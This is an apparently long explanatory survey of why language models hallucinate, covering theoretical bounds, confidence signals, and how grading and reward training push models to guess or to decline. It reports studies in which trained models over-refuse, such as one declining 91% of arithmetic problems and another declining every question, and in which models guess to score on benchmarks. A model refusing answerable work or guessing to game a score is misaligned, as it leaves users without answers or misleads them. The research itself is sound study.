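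Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all whole numbers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on, and the true language is the multiples of 2. After seeing 8, 16 and 24, the algorithm outputs another multiple of 8, such as 32. If the adversary then shows 12, the algorithm switches to multiples of 4. It never outputs an odd number, even though the examples don't yet identify the true language.

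This is a weak guarantee for anyone using such a system, because in general the algorithm can't determine when it has made its last error. Prompts weaken it further. If the list is finite and there are no prompts, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. With prompts, no fixed number is enough, even with only two languages on the list. In their example, both languages contain every string that starts with a. One also contains the strings of odd length that start with b, and the other contains those of even length. The adversary shows only strings that start with a, then asks for one that starts with b, so the algorithm has to guess. Without the prompt, it could have kept to strings that start with a. A language model asked for a stranger's birthday is in the same position.

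### Validity against breadth

The algorithm avoids errors by being cautious, and it may end up using an ever smaller part of the true language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether this narrowing is necessary. Their extreme case is a model that only writes "I am a language model", which is always true but useless. They require a model to achieve both validity and breadth as its training set grows. Validity means giving no probability to false strings, and breadth means giving some probability to every true string it hasn't seen.

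They proved that no model that writes one token at a time can both produce only valid strings and be able to produce every valid string missing from its training data, for any list of languages on which Gold's identification problem has no solution. This includes most interesting lists. Suppose a model did achieve both. Its possible outputs, together with its training examples, would then be exactly the true language. A program can check whether a token-by-token model could output a given string, so it could compare the model's outputs with each candidate language and eventually identify the true one. But Gold's problem has no solution for these lists, so no such model exists.

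A model fails this standard of breadth if it leaves out even one true string. A looser standard allows a much more favourable result. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have found an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors and still covers half of the true language, for any list whose entries can be numbered. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and those can make up the other half.

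Panigrahi and colleagues also study uncountable lists, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every error rate above zero, they construct a list on which that rate is the lowest an algorithm can achieve. On another list, the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. But uncountable lists must include languages that no finite text could describe, so these results have little bearing on an assistant that answers questions.

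Kalavasis and colleagues found that the conflict between validity and breadth disappears if the algorithm also sees false strings, labelled as false. They take this as an argument for human feedback in post-training. This result also concerns what happens eventually. For arbitrary facts, the labels would help slowly, because telling a model that someone's birthday isn't June 15 still leaves 364 possible dates.

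### New statements are nearly always false

Das and Srivastava return to Kalai and Vempala's setting, where true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from the unseen false ones. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, a model that innovates also hallucinates with a probability of at least

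1 − K/|U|

At most K of the unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be true, so the probability that any one of them is true is at most K/|U|. With a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, an unseen statement is false with a probability of at least 99.9%. This proof doesn't assume anything about whether the model is calibrated.

In this theorem, a model hallucinates if it gives even one false statement a probability above zero. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any model that uses plain sampling hallucinates by this definition. The rate of false statements is more informative. Das and Srivastava's bound relates it to the rate of new statements. Nearly all new statements are false when true ones are rare.

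The size of the training set does not appear in this bound, so Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone can't prevent hallucination in a model that innovates. More data can still help indirectly, because a model trained on more facts needs to go beyond them less often.

Like Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the argument does not cover facts that follow from rules, such as sums. But Das and Srivastava did test one case with some pattern in it, training simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' text that was new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. But the judges assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also accept that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination while the model still makes new statements.

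### A table and a calculator

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, using a counterexample. Their program looks up answers in a table, which includes the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates as long as the table is correct. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

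The calculator answers sums that nobody has shown it. In the world that Xu and colleagues describe, this would be risky, because f could be a function for which 3 + 8 isn't 11. The calculator avoids this risk because its designer already knew the rules of arithmetic, and Xu and colleagues exempt outside knowledge of this kind. The calculator is also badly calibrated, so Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't require it to make errors.

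A program that answers from a table can't state any fact missing from the table. It may also fail on a question worded differently from the table's entry. A designer could add a component that matches questions by meaning, but it might confuse two people with the same name, and errors would return. The program is a counterexample to the claim that every possible model hallucinates, but it doesn't show that a program as versatile as ChatGPT could avoid errors completely.

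Breadth, as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, requires a model to be capable of producing every true statement, whether or not anyone asks for it. But a user loses something only when the model declines a question it would have answered correctly. If the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday, the user loses almost nothing when it declines.

Declining to answer therefore prevents wrong answers but can also lose right ones, and how many are lost depends on how well the model can tell them apart. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. If it could tell exactly which answers were wrong, it could decline those 300 questions and keep all 700 right answers. If it recognised 90% of its wrong answers but also mistook 10% of its right ones for errors, declining whenever it detected an error would leave 630 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it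 couldn't tell them apart at all, it could avoid all errors only by declining every question.

### What the proofs imply for different models

Some hallucination is unavoidable in practice for base models. Pretraining leaves them roughly calibrated, so the bounds based on rare facts apply to them.

Any model that must always answer will make errors when it lacks the information it needs, whether or not it is calibrated. The prompt that asks for a string starting with b shows this more directly than the diagonal argument, which needs a specially constructed truth. Such errors can be rare if the training data covers most of what people ask. Majumdar adds that supplying the missing information can in principle remove these errors for factual questions, but not for creative writing, where the right answer partly depends on the reader.

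If a model may decline to answer, and declining doesn't count as an error, these proofs still allow it to avoid every falsehood. But to do so, it must leave some questions unanswered, and in most of the settings that Kalavasis and colleagues studied, there must be some true statements it can't produce.

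## Can a model tell when it is guessing, and why does it guess anyway?

Declining to answer works well as a way to avoid errors only if something in the model, or in the pattern of its answers, separates what the model knows from what it is guessing.

Researchers usually measure how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random signal would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks answers, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated.

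### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried the most direct method. They let a model answer a question, showed it the question again with that answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gave to "(A)" is P(True). Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a version in which the model chooses between the words "True" and "False", and calculated it from the scores z that the model gives those two tokens:

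P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

If "True" scores 2 and "False" scores 0.5, P(True) is 0.82. The model never has to write a percentage.

Kadavath and colleagues asked models to rate the probability that their own answers were correct on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths problems and programming. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, most ratings were close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the ratings for short answers. For example, if Thomas Jefferson appears twice among five answers to a question about the third US president, that is some evidence against James Monroe.

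They also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. An extra output on the model learned to predict the label, and its estimate is called P(IK). The table gives its AUROC on questions held back from training. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

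| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Final word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but was not far above chance on stories, where it gave low scores to nearly everything. The predictor may have learned which questions are hard for any model rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, but the effect was small.

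### Agreement in meaning

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers on different draws, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The difficulty is that a model that knows the answer may also word it differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used a second language model to check whether each answer implied the other. Two answers went into the same group if the implication held in both directions. The semantic entropy is then

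SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, or simply the group's share of the draws.

Suppose five of ten draws give June 15 in various wordings, three give July 3 and two give January 1. The semantic entropy is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten draws gave the same date and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates. Ordinary entropy is calculated on the exact strings, so it would be 2.30 even if the model gave the right date every time but worded it ten different ways.

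Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Semantic entropy therefore ranked a right answer above a wrong one in about four out of five pairs. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might match semantic entropy in more capable models.

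Ten draws cost about ten times as much as one. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use a single answer instead and measure the model's uncertainty at each token. They take the average and the highest value in the answer and compare both with the values for tokens in answers known to be right:

score = √(F(average) × F(highest))

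F(x) is the share of tokens in correct answers whose entropy is x or lower. If an answer's average token entropy is higher than that of 80% of those tokens, and its highest token entropy is higher than that of 95%, the score is 0.87, which suggests a hallucination.

Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty jumps at the start of a false claim and halves within a token. A spike that short barely changes the average of a long answer, so it makes sense to use the highest value instead. In tests on ten models and eight question sets, Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance between their score and methods that need several samples.

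### Reading the activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text, may contain information that is missing from its final probabilities. Researchers usually look for it by training a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether an answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues included one in their comparison, where its average AUROC was 0.687. It did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions.

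Terven and colleagues found the same weakness in a more powerful approach. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 open model, to judge whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to trivia questions. When they used ordinary P(True) to decide which answers to release, the system answered 20.2% of new trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the trained judge, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. But on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, a scoring rule that penalised errors gave the trained judge a lower score than declining every question would have earned. A signal that works well on one kind of question can fail on another, and developers can't anticipate every kind that users will ask.

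### Features for known and unknown names

A classifier shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that do affect the behaviour of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

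The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. For each feature, they calculated the difference between how often it was active at the last token of known names and at the last token of unknown ones. A few features in the middle layers separated the two groups across all four kinds of name. One was active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown, for "20 Angry Men" and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

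Ferrando and colleagues then added a large multiple of the unknown-name pattern to the smaller chat model's activations while it processed a question. The model declined to answer almost every time, even when the question was about a famous player. It normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when they added the known-name pattern. Refusals also fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-name pattern. For comparison, they added random patterns of the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

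The autoencoder was trained on the base model, yet the patterns it found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining had produced a way of recognising names, and post-training had connected it to the reply "I don't have access to that information".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can happen even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper he did not write, because his name was familiar enough to turn off the default.

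Familiarity with a name is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can correctly answer a question about that person. A model's training data may include many of Kalai's papers but not Kalai's birthday. A signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones would then make the model more likely to guess the date.

### Falsehoods that repeat

All these signals have trouble detecting a falsehood that the model has learned as fact. If a model has absorbed a common myth, its ten draws agree, so the semantic entropy is zero, and its uncertainty at each token is also low. P(True) relies on the same model to judge the answer, and that model has learned the myth. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors.

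Figures from Kalai and colleagues show how common repeated errors are. In February 2026 they tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered normally in one condition, and in the other it answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's accuracy minus its penalised score, so they are correct to within about a point.

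| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Drawing one extra sample removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, so most of their mistakes were guesses that changed from one sample to the next. It removed only a third of the errors for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining errors are falsehoods that the model produced twice, or at least judged to be consistent.

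Newer models may repeat a larger share of their errors. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always repeated its mistakes, so a signal based on disagreement between its answers would have missed nearly all of them. Most errors in those tests came from reading pictures, so the result may not apply to questions about birthdays.

Signals of uncertainty also flag some correct answers as probable errors. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". Both were right, but they were flagged because the grouping treated them as different answers.

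### From the signal to the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced how a model chooses between answering and declining. They studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that could not be answered from the information available and answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about things nobody knows, while others came with a passage that left out the necessary fact.

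They looked at the scores just before the model writes its first token. Let z_c be the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and z_a the highest score of any token that would begin a refusal such as "Unsure". The margin is

Δ = z_c − z_a

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

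A language model's layers contain many small components, and each adds its output to a running total, so Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into one contribution from each component. They gave every component an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the settings toward 1 in one run and toward 0 in another. Components that stayed off in the first run promote declining, and those that stayed on in the second promote answering. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of all components.

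The components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that oppose it. Even when the model eventually declined, the running total of their effects rose towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising for longer, and the later components were too weak to reverse it.

Strengthening those later components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. A small classifier that took the circuit's contributions as separate inputs did better than either setting. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and cut wrongful refusals to 12.7%. So the components carried information that the model lost when it added their contributions together.

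This is good evidence that a model can contain a usable signal and fail to use it, but weaker evidence that models answer too readily, since these models wrongly declined slightly more often than they wrongly answered. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most invented birthdays. Detecting those errors seems to call for a different signal than detecting unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on the unanswerable questions, perhaps because a model can pick the same irrelevant name from a passage every time it is sampled.

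### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle make a model more likely to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Under this rule declining is never the best response, and the proof is short. Suppose a question has n possible answers and the model gives answer i a probability pᵢ of being right. The expected score for answer i is

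1 × pᵢ + 0 × (1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ

If at least one of n possible answers is right, their probabilities of being right add up to at least one, so the largest must be at least 1/n. The best guess therefore has an expected score above zero, which is more than the model gets for declining to answer, since that scores zero.

This holds however unsure the model is. If it has no information about 1,000 people's birthdays, guessing earns an average of 2.7 points and produces about 997 wrong answers, while declining to answer earns nothing. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than declining whenever the search fails.

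Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten tests from four influential leaderboards to see how common this grading is.

| Test | What it measures | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users | Partial |
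| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include an admission of ignorance, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

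The check that compared two answers cut GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA from 44% to 14%, but it also reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models. A developer who adds the check would therefore see the more reliable version ranked lower on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy.

The survey shows how developers' headline tests are graded, but not how much those grades influence training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose data, methods and finished models. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Most of the ten tests also cover reasoning, code or following instructions, so a habit of guessing learned there would have to carry over to questions about obscure people.

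Training encourages guessing more directly when the reward is one for a right answer and zero for everything else, because no outcome then makes declining more likely. Suppose a model tries a question eight times, declines twice, guesses wrongly five times and guesses correctly once. The average reward is 1/8. Training typically raises the probability of responses that beat the average and lowers the rest, so the correct guess becomes more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If no guess is right, all eight responses earn zero and their probabilities don't change.

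### What post-training does to calibration

Training with rewards also distorts a model's probabilities. The best-known example is in two charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which compare the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 points after.

Kadavath and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in models they had trained on human preferences. Reward training concentrates probability on the responses that score best, much as a low temperature does. Raising the temperature to 2.5 when calculating the probabilities mostly restored calibration on three tests. On a question with two options, that setting turns a confidence of 95% into 76%.

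Changing the temperature never alters the order of the options, so the model must have kept much of the underlying information. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no single temperature could correct. Reward training has become much more intensive since 2022, so their temperature adjustment may no longer be enough.

### Teaching a model to answer beyond its knowledge

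Training a model on example answers can also make it more likely to answer without knowing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before this training.

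Hallucination can fall at first during training and rise later, as OpenAI notes in a summary of the study. Early on, the model mainly gets better at using what it knows. Later it memorises the unfamiliar answers, and may learn from this to state things that its earlier knowledge doesn't support. Stopping training early avoids most of the harm. The same problem can arise when people write example replies for an assistant to imitate. If they look up an obscure date and include it, the assistant practises giving a specific date in reply to a question it couldn't have answered.

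In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao altered mathematics problems so that they had no answer, for example by removing necessary information. Standard reinforcement training, which improves performance on ordinary problems, reduced how often models declined to answer the altered problems, in some cases by more than 80%. This result is expected from the example with eight attempts, since problems in the training set always have an answer and declining never earns a reward.

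OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to show a similar pattern. In April 2025 the company reported results on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more right claims as well as more wrong ones. Its accuracy was 59%, against 47% for o1. But o4-mini's accuracy was only 36%, which OpenAI attributed partly to its smaller size. These figures don't isolate the effect of reward training, because the models also differed in other ways.

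A later comparison by Kalai and colleagues comes closer to separating a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. They tested o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only right answers would receive credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
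| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, their error rates were almost the same, so GPT-5-mini's advantage on the plain questions came almost entirely from declining to answer. The questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When it wasn't told to guess, 43% of its answers were right. The instruction to guess made it answer about another 62% of the test's questions but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points, so it got roughly one in eleven of those extra questions right. If it couldn't recognise its own guesses, the instruction would have raised its accuracy far more.

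### Habib's forecast

In April 2024 Raza Habib, a co-founder of the London startup Humanloop, told a Fortune conference that hallucination could be solved "within a year". Habib argued that base models are already well calibrated and that training on human preferences undoes this. Developers only had to find a way to preserve the knowledge, he said, because it "is kind of there already".

The deadline passed in the same month that OpenAI reported the higher rates for o3 and o4-mini. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The models invented three answers: a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

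Habib was largely right about the premise. The GPT-4 charts show that the model was calibrated before reinforcement learning and lost calibration afterwards. Adjusting the temperature repairs the calibration, which suggests that the model retains, in some form, information about when it is guessing. GPT-5-mini's refusals show that a finished assistant can use that information well.

Most of the evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell considerably, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely. It could compare the listed answers but was much worse at recognising that all of them were wrong. Recognising this is closer to what a model has to do before it declines to answer an open question.

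Preserving calibration would not have been enough to prevent these errors, because a calibrated model can still produce a date when every date is equally unlikely. The model also has to decline to answer when every option has a low probability, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

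## Can training teach a model to decline when it does not know?

If right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy, the natural remedy is to change the grading. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI propose a score of one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that depends on a confidence threshold t:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

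p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t. So answering gains points on average when p is above t and loses points when p is below it. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
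|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Some school exams, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it declines. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more can depend on a number neither was given. They also want the main tests, such as SWE-bench, to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test does little while the others still reward guessing.

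### Stating the rule without training

A developer can put such a rule in the prompt without changing the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% confident. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had held back.

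The results below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

| Prompt | Answer rate | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The simple instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would otherwise have got right. It made Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, decline to answer 99.8% of the questions. Stating the payoffs prevented most of GPT-5 mini's loss of correct answers. But a program that ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and released the top 56% did slightly better; 32% of the answers it released were wrong.

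### Training on examples of "I don't know"

The first training methods used examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a set of training questions and checked its answers. They then wrote out each question with its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Ordinary training on this text taught the model to answer and then say whether it was sure.

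They measured the result with average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects from the MMLU exam collection that were left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with the method and 67.4 after ordinary training on the same questions. But on left-out subjects from ParaRel, another set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with the method and 78.1 without it.

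The examples still contain correct answers that the model didn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that training on those encourages hallucination. Replacing them with "I don't know" avoids this, but the model may then decline far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this replacement in *TruthRL*, using factual questions from a collection called CRAG. They drew 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label only if every answer was wrong. The trained model then declined 91.3% of school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and got 2.4% right. With prompting alone, the model had got 83.0% right.

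Even if a strict test is used to select questions on one subject that a model can't answer, training it to decline them can make it decline questions on another subject that it could answer. The labels marking which questions the model can answer also go out of date, because they are made before training changes the model.

### Rewards with three values

Training with rewards avoids fixed labels because it scores whatever the model currently writes. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

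Suppose a group has two responses, one that declines and one that gives a wrong date. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both get −1 and training can't favour either. If declining gets 0 instead, it beats the wrong date. If the date had been right, declining would have scored below it and become less likely. This three-value reward can therefore encourage declining on questions the model always fails and discourage it on questions the model can answer.

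The table shows how this affected Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, both when the model received retrieved documents with each question and when it had to answer from memory.

| Condition and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Documents, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Documents, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
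| Memory, prompting only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Memory, two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Memory, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

When the model answered from memory, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers by 28 points and right answers by only 1.4 points. A model that declined at random would have lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the training drew on information about what the model knew. Accuracy was about four points lower with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued reward in both conditions.

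The habit of declining also transferred better than it did with labelled examples. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, its wrong answers from memory fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. On the arithmetic problems, the trained model declined only 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right.

Changing the reward for declining changes how often a model declines and how often it answers wrongly. When given documents, Llama answered 26.9% of questions wrongly and declined 15.4% with a reward of −0.5. With a reward of +0.5, it answered 15.8% wrongly and declined 33.7%, but the share it answered correctly fell by about seven points.

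In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much larger swings in smaller models. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and declining scored r. Under this rule, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

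| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, declining earned the same as the average blind guess among four options, so it's not surprising that both models stopped declining. When the reward was +0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, and without the option to decline, it got 46.8% of the questions right, which would earn an average of −0.06 points per question, compared with a guaranteed +0.3 for declining. Qwen got 67.5% right, worth +0.35 per question, so it had less to gain from declining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences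 of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

Jha and colleagues met the opposite problem on competition mathematics, where the model must write its own answer. Granite declined 0.03% of the problems before training and none afterwards, with a reward of −0.25. A reward can strengthen only what the model writes, and Granite almost never wrote "I don't know". When they first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then used a reward of −0.5, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%. Choosing the "I don't know" examples based on what Granite had got wrong, instead of at random, worked less well, with 34% of its answers wrong and 21% right. Jha and colleagues blame the large share of "I don't know" in those examples, from which the model never recovered.

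### How far a reward moves a model

A small calculation shows why modest changes in the settings can have such large effects. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The model then maximises

Σ new(y) × reward(y) − β × D(new‖old)

where the sum runs over all responses y. Setting the slope to zero for each response, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives the solution:

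new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

A small β allows large changes. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put the usual range of β at 0.001 to 0.05 in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Take a model that is right on 40% of questions, wrong on 58% and declines 2%, with rewards of +1, −1 and 0. Suppose that it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training can then only make answering as a whole more or less likely, and the reward that counts is the average for an answer:

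(0.40 − 0.58) / 0.98 = −0.184

With β = 0.05, the weight on answering becomes 0.98 × exp(−0.184 / 0.05), or 0.025. The weight on declining stays at 0.02, since its reward is zero. The model therefore declines 0.02 / 0.045 of the time, or about 45%. With β = 0.02, the weight on answering falls to 0.0001, and the model declines more than 99% of the time.

In this example, the model earns the most reward by declining every question. Answering loses points on average, and the model cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, so it also declines the 40% of questions it would have answered correctly.

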